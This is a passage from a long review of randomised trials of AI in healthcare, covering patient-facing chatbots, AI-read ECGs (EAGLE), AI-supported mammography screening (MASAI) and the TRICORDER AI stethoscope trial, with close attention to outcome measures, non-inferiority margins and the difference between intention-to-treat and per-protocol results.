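| Understanding | Questions after the conversation, or experts' ratings of the transcript | Patients may feel better informed than they are |
| Intention | A survey straight after the conversation | Stating an intention costs nothing, and people may give the answer they think the researchers want |
| Action | Appointment, prescription and pharmacy records; follow-up calls and surveys | Records miss people who stay at home or go elsewhere; calls rely on memory and on who answers |
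| Health | Symptom questionnaires, repeat visits, admissions, deaths | Serious events are rare, and minor illnesses clear up anyway |

Intentions are the easiest of these to collect in large numbers. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on the Symptomate website, where users reported what care they meant to seek after receiving the site's advice. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a randomised trial, American adults rated from 0 to 100 their intention to have a colonoscopy or a stool test within 12 months. Neither measure shows whether people got the care or screening they intended to get. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, 2025), a trial with 2,671 parents of Chinese schoolgirls, came closer to measuring behaviour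 by counting daughters who had received the vaccine or had an appointment for it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured a health outcome in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, where experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

Researchers who rely on follow-up surveys can lose most of their participants. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested a chatbot in the Google Health app for preparing for a doctor's appointment. They randomised 5,960 people, of whom 1,656 started and 802 supplied the 866 conversations in the analysis. In surveys straight afterwards, 73.8% of those who used the preparation chatbot felt ready for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used a plain chatbot built on the same model. Two weeks later, they had follow-up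 answers for only 95 conversations, 22 of them from the control arm, which is too few to show what difference the preparation made at the visit.

The exclusions may also have biased the earlier comparison. Tan and colleagues kept 46% of the conversations with the preparation chatbot and 37% of those with the plain one. They dropped conversations that were empty or not about health (42% with the preparation chatbot, 46% with the plain one) and conversations started outside the intended entry point (9% and 15%). Both exclusions depended on what people did after randomisation, so the people left in the two arms might differ.

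### A chatbot in the waiting room

Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist without a referral letter. PreA, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, is meant to supply the missing information. It questions the patient and writes a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist reads the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PreA with 111 specialists from 24 disciplines at two hospitals in western China between February and April 2025.

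Research staff approached people in waiting rooms who were due to see one of these specialists. They assessed 2,332 people and randomly assigned 2,138 to use PreA alone, use it with a staff member's help, or not use it. The analysis includes 2,069 people, about a fifth of them relatives or other carers. The main comparison was between using PreA alone and not using it.

| Primary outcome | PreA alone | No PreA | Relative change (95% confidence interval) |
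|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes | −28.7% (−34.8 to −22.7) |
| Specialist's rating of the report's value, 1 to 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 | +113.1% (107.4 to 118.7) |
| Patient's rating of ease of communication, 1 to 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 | +16.0% (13.5 to 18.5) |

Patients who used PreA with a staff member's help did no better than those who used it alone, which suggests that a hospital would not need to provide that help.

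The physician Sanjay Basu reviews the trial in a commentary, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026). He objects to the percentages for the two ratings, since a gain of two points on a five-point scale sounds far larger as "113%". He also doubts the ratings themselves, because patients knew whether they had used PreA, and specialists in the control arm received a report with only the patient's age and sex, so almost any medical history would have looked useful by comparison.

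Basu trusts the consultation times most because they came from electronic records. The saving was about 1.3 minutes per consultation, with an interval of roughly 1.0 to 1.5. Specialists spent 0.25 minutes reading a PreA report, compared with 0.07 minutes for the control version, so the net saving was about 1.1 minutes. Patients spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, which Basu counts as work shifted onto them. This was probably a small burden, since they typically waited about half an hour anyway. Whether it is good to shorten a four-minute consultation depends on what doctors do with the time saved and whether they miss more.

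Tao and colleagues did not follow patients after the visit, so the trial has no evidence on whether patients took their medicines, came back or recovered. Ease of communication may help patients understand their condition, but rating it does not test what they understood. The researchers also compared clinical notes and found no significant difference between the arms in the numbers of diagnoses, tests or treatments. They take this as a sign that specialists were not simply copying the chatbot. But with only about 300 notes per arm, the comparison could have missed a sizeable change in practice. If a quarter of patients had a test, the margin of error on the difference between two arms would be about seven percentage points.

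### A trial in which both arms used the chatbot

Some of the same researchers tested a second chatbot, P&P Care, intended for places with few doctors. Patients, carers and community health workers helped design it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*) recruited participants in 11 Chinese provinces in March 2025 through local teams who spoke the dialect. The teams sought people who needed a health consultation or were willing to try one with a chatbot, so some participants may have had no pressing complaint. About 59% of all participants lived in rural areas.

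Participants in both arms consulted the chatbot, but only one arm first had access to videos, each 30 seconds or shorter, on how to start and end a conversation, manage its length and steer its content. Li and colleagues had ruled out a control arm with ordinary care because doctors were scarce and reluctant to be recorded. The trial can therefore show whether teaching people to use the chatbot helps, but not whether the chatbot is better than nothing or better than a village doctor.

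The researchers randomised 2,202 people and analysed 2,113, of whom 1,060 were in the arm with videos and 1,053 in the arm without. The primary outcome was "objective awareness of health needs", which assessors scored from each transcript without knowing which arm the participant was in. The average score was 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without. The difference was 0.61 points, and the published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.71.

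This outcome concerns the first step, understanding, and may not fully capture it. When participants rated their own awareness, the arms did not differ significantly (3.79 with the videos and 3.72 without). Li and colleagues conclude that the videos brought people's opinion of their knowledge closer to the truth. But the videos taught people how to talk to a chatbot, and the assessors saw only the conversations, which were also longer in the video arm, averaging 1,496 words against 1,222. The score may therefore partly reflect how fully people expressed their needs, regardless of what they understood afterwards. Expressing needs more fully would still be useful, given how often the Oxford participants left out important symptoms, but the trial did not measure whether it changed what anyone did next.

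Li and colleagues also compared the chatbot's conversations with 110 recordings from clinics and 110 exchanges from a telemedicine site. Experts scored the chatbot's diagnoses in the video arm at 4.13 out of 5, compared with 2.86 for the clinic doctors' and 2.30 for the telemedicine doctors'. This comparison was not randomized. Transcripts also leave out what a doctor learns by listening to a chest or taking blood pressure, and doctors examined the patient in 39% of the clinic recordings.

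### Following patients into the hospital's records

A limited search found no randomised trial that gives people a chatbot before they decide whether to seek care for their own symptoms and then records what they do. The scoping review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found a similar gap in research on prevention and recovery, where studies mainly rated the quality of a chatbot's guidance and seldom looked at whether people changed their behaviour.

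The closest trial is *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran for a month from 2 June 2025 with a large public hospital in Sichuan. Each time a patient booked online with one of 117 doctors, a computer randomized whether they received a link to a chatbot they could use before the visit, which was a day later on average. The trial covered 12,498 appointments, of which patients attended 11,666. Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had the link. The main results are intention-to-treat estimates, so they measure the effect of sending the link, whether or not patients used the chatbot.

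Offering the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, against an average of 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, against an average of 23%. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, are about 3.4 to 5.8 points for the fall and 1.1 to 4.3 for the rise. The chatbot's advice may explain both changes. In the logs, it usually attached a warning when it mentioned a medicine, but when it mentioned a test, it recommended it without reservation 94.5% of the time. Total spending per visit did not change significantly.

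Doctors decide on prescriptions and test orders, even if patients influence them. Chen and colleagues therefore also checked whether patients attended, bought their prescribed medicines and completed the tests. They found no meaningful difference on any of the three. If they had measured only intentions, they would have concluded that chatbots make patients less compliant. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of respondents who had been offered the chatbot said they would follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others.

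Both results are uncertain. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the response rate was lower among those offered the chatbot. In the records, researchers can see whether patients bought a prescribed medicine only if a doctor prescribed one, and the chatbot changed who got a prescription. The patients compared on this measure may therefore differ between the arms, even though the arms were alike at the start.

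The fall in prescribing is also large enough to warrant caution. If the whole effect came from patients who used the chatbot, their chance of a prescription fell by 4.6 ÷ 0.171, or about 27 percentage points, a very large effect for conversations that averaged 1.2 exchanges per visit. Either a single reply strongly influenced patients and doctors, or the link and its accompanying message affected people who never opened the chatbot, or chance exaggerated the result. Repeating the trial at another hospital would help to separate these explanations.

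The trial has only one, indirect measure of health. Patients offered the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the interval runs from a fall of about 2.6 points to a rise of 0.2. Patients who didn't return may have recovered sooner, gone elsewhere or given up, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that patients' health improved.

### Reaching people before they seek care

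Everyone in the Sichuan trial had already decided to see a doctor, so the trial cannot show whether a chatbot would have influenced that decision. Other trials recruit even later. *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2025) studied walk-in emergency patients. According to an interview study from the same project, staff in Berlin screened people for the trial only after triage. Clinics are convenient for researchers because the patients are there, staff can explain the study, and the records are close at hand.

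People consult chatbots at home, often before they contact a clinic. Researchers can reach them through an app. Google Research's *SymptomAI* study randomly assigned each of its 13,917 participants to one of five experimental chatbots, which interviewed them about their symptoms. This design can show which chatbot conducts the best interview, but not what people would have done without a chatbot, because every participant was assigned one.

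Another way is to enrol people while they are well, give half of them access to the chatbot and wait for some to fall ill, but this requires a very large trial. Suppose 30% of a health insurer's members develop a new symptom within three months, a fifth of those with access consult the chatbot about it, and doing so changes their chance of seeing a GP by ten percentage points. Across all members the effect is 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.6 points. If a fifth of members would see a GP in that period anyway, the trial needs about 70,000 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is feasible for an insurer with electronic claims but not for a team that relies on telephone calls. The analysts cannot restrict the comparison to members who fell ill, because the chatbot's logs record symptoms in only one arm.

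### A control group with chatbots of its own

Researchers can withhold their own chatbot from the control group, but they cannot stop people in that group from using others. Tan and colleagues cite polling in which one in four American adults used AI tools for health advice. If 50% of the people offered a new chatbot use any chatbot, and 30% of the control group do, the groups differ in exposure by only 20 percentage points. Assuming that all the chatbots work equally well, the measured difference in outcomes between the groups will be a fifth of the effect of using one.

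Chen and colleagues reduced this contamination by choosing a mostly rural population with little experience of AI. Even there, doctors whose patients had no access to the trial's chatbot guessed that 16% of those patients had used an AI tool before their visit. The choice also limits where the result applies, since patients at a city hospital may have already consulted a chatbot. Tan and colleagues instead gave their control group a plain chatbot. This made the arms easier to compare but changed the question to which of two chatbots prepares people better.

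The right control group depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A health service that is considering its own chatbot should let the control group use whatever they like, because patients will have those alternatives anyway. The same trial would be a poor guide to whether chatbots in general have changed how people seek care, and a worse one the more people in the control group use chatbots.

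### Judging whether an action was right

Doctors had decided in advance on the right course of action for each Oxford scenario. Real patients come without a predetermined right answer, and a count of visits may not show whether the right people saw a doctor. Suppose that, among 1,000 people, a chatbot persuades 30 with urgent problems to see a doctor and 30 with colds to stay at home. Both changes are improvements, but the number of visits stays the same. It would also stay the same if the chatbot sent the 30 with colds to the doctor and kept the 30 urgent cases at home.

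Researchers therefore need to judge individual cases and count missed care separately from needless care. A panel of doctors who do not know each patient's arm could do this, provided they see only what was knowable at the time, since a headache that turned out to be harmless may still have justified a trip to hospital. The panel also needs the same kind of information from both arms. Chatbot transcripts exist for only one, so researchers would have to interview every participant, including those who stayed at home and left no record, though people who became seriously ill may be the hardest to reach.

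Neither routine records nor patients' opinions can replace this work. Chen and colleagues found a fall in antibiotic prescribing, which may well be welcome because doctors in China prescribe too many antibiotics overall, but their data cannot show which patients needed them. In the Google Health trial, patients' ratings of the conversations did not correlate significantly with doctors' ratings.

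## Heart tracings and mammograms: AI added to tests already in routine use

Patients in the Sichuan trial seldom opened the chatbot they were offered. Two large trials studied software that runs automatically on tests patients are already having, so no one has to open it. EAGLE, in the United States, applied an algorithm to electrocardiograms (ECGs), the tracings of the heart's electrical activity that doctors order for many reasons. MASAI, in Sweden, applied one to mammograms, the X-rays taken in breast screening. Both trials drew their outcome data largely from records that clinics and registries keep for other purposes.

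### An alert about a weak heart

The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. People with a low ejection fraction may notice nothing at first, although treatment works best at that stage. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, readily diagnoses the condition, but according to Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*, it takes more time and resources than an ECG. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, therefore developed an algorithm that uses an ECG to identify patients likely to have a low ejection fraction.

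*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao et al., 2021) reports one of the first AI trials that its investigators described as pragmatic. They randomly assigned 120 primary care teams from 45 clinics or hospitals either to see the algorithm's results or to carry on as usual. The patients were 22,641 adults who had an ECG in routine care and no earlier diagnosis of heart failure. The primary outcome was a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction (50% or less) within 90 days of the ECG.

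Randomising teams limited contamination but reduced precision. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, estimates that the 22,641 patients provided as much information as 12,216 independent ones, a design effect of 1.85. With an average of 189 patients per team, an intracluster correlation of only about 0.005 would produce that loss.

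When the algorithm flagged a patient, the clinician received a report in the patient's electronic record and an email suggesting an echocardiogram. Yao, McCoy and colleagues (2019) describe how they developed the report with several groups of physicians in *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening*.

| | Teams shown AI results | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
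| All patients | 11,573 | 11,068 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Patients flagged by the algorithm | 692 | 664 |
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| Flagged patients with a new diagnosis | 19.5% | 14.5% |

The tool led to about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. The odds of a diagnosis were 1.32 times as high as under usual care (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61). The published P value of 0.007 would normally go with an interval whose lower limit is about 1.08, so one figure may be a misprint, but both indicate a real increase.

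The algorithm also analysed the control patients' ECGs without showing anyone the results. Flagged patients in the two arms can be compared fairly because the flag did not depend on anything a clinician did. Among these patients, the extra scans found low ejection fraction about as often as the scans clinicians would have ordered anyway. According to *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, 22.1% of the flagged patients scanned in the AI arm had an ejection fraction of 40% or less, the more serious range, compared with 22.7% in the control arm.

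Flagged patients account for only about 35 of the roughly 58 extra diagnoses in the AI arm. This split is approximate because the percentages are rounded, but much of the increase seems to have come from patients the clinicians received no email about. Chance or differences between the teams could explain this, or the alerts may have made clinicians more watchful in general.

### Half the flagged patients had no scan

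The algorithm ran automatically, but a clinician still had to act on its result, and half of the flagged patients in the AI arm did not have an echocardiogram. Some may have had good reasons not to have one, such as an illness that made the result irrelevant. Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool are more likely to diagnose* describes wide variation between clinicians. Those who followed the recommendations most often were twice as likely to diagnose the condition as those who followed them least. This comparison was not randomised, so the difference may partly reflect how keen the clinicians were.

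*Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that clinicians who neither ordered a scan nor gave a reason received further emails. These reminders make EAGLE less pragmatic on the PRECIS-2 scale for adherence than its name suggests, unless a health service that buys the tool will send them too. A service could do so because automated reminders are cheap, but one that leaves them out should expect a smaller effect.

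Randomisation should have given both arms about the same number of people with weak hearts. Clinicians in the AI arm found more of them because they scanned more of the right patients. A new diagnosis is a process outcome, however, and doesn't show whether those patients then lived longer or stayed out of hospital. The cost-effectiveness analysis estimates this with a model that combines EAGLE's detection rates with the benefits of treatment in earlier drug trials. The estimate depends on the assumption that people whose weak hearts were found through an algorithm respond to treatment as the participants in those trials did.

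Later trials have repeated the finding on diagnosis. The meta-analysis combines EAGLE with a trial of 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan and one of 1,195 pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria, and estimates that AI screening makes a new diagnosis 1.36 times as likely (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.64). The Taiwanese trial, reported by Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, increased diagnoses in a different way. An August 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, explains that the alerts there mainly led ward doctors to consult a cardiologist, and that scans found more disease even though they were no more frequent as a result. The review adds that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was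 designed to show long-term benefit to patients.

### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The second reader catches some cancers that the first misses, but radiologists are scarce and most mammograms are normal. MASAI tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need two readers.

The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score and, after a first look at the higher-risk images, could turn on marks around suspicious areas. Their instructions were to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the software was obviously wrong. In the control arm, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

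Over about 20 months from April 2021, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden, and 105,934 of them entered the trial. The first report covered 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), screening in that report detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and required 44.3% fewer readings with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) later covered all the women in the trial.

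| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

Detection was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and the number of readings fell by 44.2%. Reading time may not have fallen by the same proportion, because scores and marks on the screen may make each reading faster or slower. Almost all of the 83 additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, so the number of women who had unnecessary tests hardly changed.

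The advantage grew from 20% in the first report to 29% in the second. Hernström and colleagues suggest that it grew because the radiologists were learning to work with the software and coming to trust it. Subtracting the first report's figures from the second's leaves roughly 94 cancers with AI and 58 without among the last 26,000 or so women, a ratio of about 1.6. These numbers are so small that chance could explain the increase in the ratio.

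The radiologists often overruled the software, recalling only 38.9% of the women it placed in the highest-risk group despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. The low number of false positives therefore depended on radiologists who were confident enough to dismiss most of these warnings.

### What "non-inferior" means

Interval cancers are the main worry in screening programmes. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that are diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the mammogram but missed by the readers, and others grew quickly afterwards. If a single radiologist working with AI missed more cancers than two radiologists do, the number of interval cancers should rise, so the primary outcome in MASAI was the interval cancer rate.

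An ordinary trial tests whether two methods differ. Failing to find a difference does not prove that they are equally good, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. In a non-inferiority trial, the researchers state beforehand how much worse the new method could be and still be acceptable. This limit is called the margin. They then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference between the methods lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

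*Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the trial's registration, counts the trial as successful if the interval cancer rate with AI is no more than 20% higher than without. It justifies this margin only by the balance between interval cancers and workload. In drug trials, researchers often derive the margin from how far the standard treatment outperforms a placebo, so that a non-inferior drug must keep most of that advantage. The equivalent for MASAI would be to derive it from the number of interval cancers that a second reader prevents, but the registration contains no such calculation. The 20% is a judgement about what a programme might accept in exchange for much less work. At the control arm's rate, a 20% increase would mean one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened.

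*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without (93 cases). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of the interval was below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

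It passed narrowly. Recalculating the interval from these counts shows that two more interval cancers in the AI arm, 84 instead of 82, would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20. With about 90 cases in each arm, the observed rate had to be roughly 10% lower with AI for the interval to stay below the margin. A system whose true rate equalled that of double reading would therefore have passed only about one time in four. Even with more than 100,000 women, the trial was fairly small for studying an event that happens to fewer than two in a thousand.

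The result rules out, at the usual confidence level, an increase in interval cancers of more than 18%, but it does not establish a decrease. The best estimate of the ratio is 0.88, but the data are also compatible with no change (P = 0.41), and the registration had reserved the word "superior" for a statistically and clinically significant fall. Some coverage missed this uncertainty. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases" in interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) quotes a radiologist, Ignacio Miranda Gómez, calling the 12% reduction a "clinically relevant improvement". Fewer interval cancers in the AI arm were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences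 only descriptively.

In MASAI, 99.3% of the women assigned to AI-supported reading received it, so non-adherence, which can make a worse method look non-inferior, was hardly an issue. However, the same 16 radiologists read images for both arms, rolling a die before each session to choose the arm. If working with the software taught them to spot cancers better without it, the control arm would have benefited too. That would have made the AI's advantage look smaller, but it would not have hidden harm from dropping the second reader.

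### Early cancers or harmless ones

Screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. This is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery, radiotherapy and worry with no benefit. An AI system that finds more cancers may find more of these.

Adding the interval cancers to those detected at screening gives 420 cancers in the AI arm and 355 in the control arm. Random assignment should have put nearly equal numbers of women with cancer in each arm, so the extra 65 or so cases (95% confidence interval about 10 to 120) are mostly cancers that went undiagnosed in the control arm. Some of these will be diagnosed at a later screening, perhaps when they are harder to treat, while others might never have come to the woman's attention. Two years of follow-up is not enough to tell the two groups apart.

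The types of cancer found give some clues about overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues emphasise that detection of low-grade in situ cancer, the kind most often linked to overdiagnosis, did not rise, with three cases in each arm. (An in situ cancer has not spread into the surrounding tissue.) The AI arm had 53 more invasive cancers, including ten more of the aggressive triple-negative type, but 33 of those 53 were grade I, the least aggressive grade of invasive cancer. An expert panel's position paper of July 2026, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit and not overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Dangerous cancers caught early fit that description, but so do many cancers that would have stayed harmless.

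A fall in advanced cancers would be better evidence. Across screen-detected and interval cancers, 82 women in the AI arm and 96 in the control arm had a tumour larger than 20 millimetres. If AI brings diagnoses forward, it should reduce the number of large tumours, but the ratio of 0.85 has a confidence interval of about 0.63 to 1.14, so the difference could also be due to chance.

Overdiagnosis also complicates the result that most clearly favours AI. Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Detecting harmless cancers raises sensitivity. If all 65 surplus cancers were harmless, excluding them would lower sensitivity in the AI arm to about 77% and remove much of the gain. That assumption is extreme, and the true figure is probably between 77% and 80.5%.

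The next screening round could help settle the matter. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, women in the AI arm should then have fewer cancers to find, and fewer advanced ones. Hernström and colleagues say long-term follow-up would have to confirm such a fall. In October 2026 Sánchez counted three planned analyses from MASAI, none with overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an endpoint.

### What the existing tests and records contributed

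Both trials could be large because taking part required little effort from anyone. MASAI had no exclusion criteria. Women learned about the trial from their ordinary invitation letters and text reminders, and the Swedish ethics authority waived written consent, so women had to act only if they wanted to stay out. Only 172 (0.2%) opted out. A computer in the hospital's image archive assigned each examination to an arm after the radiographer had taken the images. The women did not know which arm they were in, and because almost everyone who came for screening took part, MASAI avoided the bias of relying on volunteers.

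Clinicians in both trials did not have to remember to use the software, unlike those in trials of a separate device, who may leave it unused when they are busy. Transpara failed to process 342 examinations. Radiologists read these in the standard way, and the researchers still counted the women in the AI arm, as intention-to-treat analysis requires.

In EAGLE, researchers used electronic health records both to identify eligible patients and to follow their outcomes. Jin, Noseworthy and Yao (2024), in *Assessing Artificial Intelligence Solution Effectiveness*, note that the same tools supplied the health system's own measures of quality. Two of the three worked on EAGLE, and Noseworthy has filed patents with the Mayo Clinic on applying AI to ECGs, so they have a stake in the approach. They still acknowledge that different sites may measure or define a condition differently, and that outcomes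 nobody routinely records are unavailable. They recommend outcomes that depend little on a clinic's habits, such as death from any cause rather than from a particular one. They also doubt that trials within routine care are as cheap as they look, since part of the cost moves from the research budget to nurses, doctors and administrators.

Routine records suited MASAI's question better than they would suit a question about health in EAGLE. Patients in EAGLE could be diagnosed only if someone ordered a scan, and the tool was meant to prompt scans, so the control arm's records leave out more of the people with weak hearts. An interval cancer, by contrast, usually comes to light because a woman notices a lump or another symptom, whichever way radiologists read her mammogram. For cancers detected at screening, the MASAI researchers checked the regional cancer registry and the patient records of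 everyone recalled. They also planned to wait six months after the two-year follow-up before analysing interval cancers, so that late entries could reach the registry.

Interval cancers are closer to a patient outcome than a new diagnosis of a weak heart is, because they are the cancers that screening failed to catch in time. They are still a substitute measure for deaths from breast cancer, which screening is meant to reduce.

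### Other screening programmes

MASAI ran in one region of Sweden, with one brand of mammography machine and one AI system. Eleven of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. Less experienced readers might follow the software's warnings more often and recall many more healthy women.

Results depend on the existing routine as much as on the people. Radiologists recalled 1.9% of women in MASAI's control arm. In a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues discuss, radiologists recalled 6.2% of women without AI and 6.6% with it. Detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, but the comparison group was earlier patients, and two readers still examined every mammogram, so AI saved no work. In two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, a single reader with AI detected only 4% to 5% more cancers than two readers. Those studies used different software and presented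 its findings to radiologists differently. MASAI's 29% rise in detection therefore applies to one arrangement of software and staff.

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to eliminate. MASAI's results do not show how a single reader with AI compares with a single reader alone.

The software has changed as well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study from January 2026, applied two versions to past mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, more of these mammograms would go to a second reader with the newer version. For interval cancers, the two versions were almost identical, at 45.0% and 44.5%, so the upgrade may have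 little effect on MASAI's primary outcome.

ScienceBlog reports that randomised trials of AI in breast screening are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, and that several programmes in Sweden and Denmark have already adopted AI because they are short of radiologists. For heart disease, Mayo Clinic's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study Of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software* describes another cluster-randomised trial among outpatients. Its main outcome is the rate of diagnosis, as in EAGLE, but it counts only diagnoses with an ejection fraction of 40% or less, a stricter threshold.

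## The AI stethoscope in British general practice: when few clinicians use the tool

The algorithm in EAGLE read every ECG automatically. TRICORDER, a trial in general practices in north-west London, tested software that checks for the same heart weakness through a stethoscope, so it works only when a clinician uses the device. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, found that giving 96 practices the stethoscope did not increase diagnoses of heart failure. Five months earlier, news outlets had reported that patients in the same trial who were examined with it were more than twice as likely to receive that diagnosis.

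British GPs have good reason to want help diagnosing heart failure. According to the trial's protocol (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), 70% to 80% of new diagnoses follow an emergency admission to hospital, although most of these patients had already seen someone in primary care. Early symptoms such as breathlessness and tiredness have many other causes. A GP who suspects heart failure orders a blood test, and the result determines how urgently the patient gets an echocardiogram and a specialist's opinion.

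The stethoscope, made by the Californian company Eko Health, records heart sounds and a simple ECG for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then give yes-or-no results for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, heart valve disease, and atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The review *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* cites a study of 2,960 American adults in which such a device scored 0.85 for detecting a low ejection fraction, meaning that the algorithm would rate a patient with the condition as more likely to have it than a patient without it 85% of the time.

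### One training session and no duty to use it

Between October 2023 and May 2024, a computer assigned each of 205 practices to receive the stethoscope or continue as usual. The 96 practices with the device had 701,933 registered patients, and the 109 without it had 851,242. The protocol called for one training session for clinicians in the stethoscope group. Trainers were to put a stethoscope in every consulting room, install an app on clinicians' own phones, pair every phone with every stethoscope and show clinicians how to take a recording. The regional health service had approved a guideline on what to do with a positive result.

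After that, clinicians decided when to use the device and on whom. Researchers followed patients through the NHS's pooled GP and hospital records. The first primary outcome was any new diagnosis code for heart failure, and the second compared diagnoses made in the community with those made through hospital admission.

These choices would score highly on PRECIS-2 for adherence and follow-up. Recruitment was less typical of routine care, because the researchers enrolled practices that had expressed an interest and excluded any with poor wireless or mobile coverage in their consulting rooms. Uptake might therefore be even lower in an average practice.

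The algorithm is designed to detect a low ejection fraction, but the trial's outcome also included heart failure diagnoses in people with a normal one. Kelshiker and colleagues chose this broader measure because British records seldom specify the type of heart failure, and because they thought taking part might make clinicians more alert to every type.

### Who is compared with whom

The intention-to-treat analysis compares all patients registered at the 96 practices that had the device with all those registered at the other 109. It includes people who never saw a doctor that year and people whose doctor did not use the device. The rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The researchers found no difference in where patients received the diagnosis either. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes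 in primary care examined* reports that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not rise significantly on this analysis.

The per-protocol analysis starts from the patients whom clinicians examined with the device. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains the next steps in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). The researchers had enough information to link only about half of these patients to health records, so they left out the rest. They then used a propensity score to match the remaining patients with similar people from the control practices who had seen a clinician face to face at least once. The score estimates from recorded characteristics how likely a clinician would be to examine a person with the device.

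| | Intention-to-treat | Per-protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Device group | All 701,933 patients of the 96 practices | Examined patients with linked records, about half of those examined |
| Comparison group | All 851,242 patients of the 109 practices | Similar patients of control practices who had at least one face-to-face consultation |
| What put people in the device group | Random assignment of their practice | A clinician's decision to use the device, and a successful link to the records |
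| Ratio of heart failure diagnoses (95% interval) | 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02) | 2.33 (1.28 to 4.26) |

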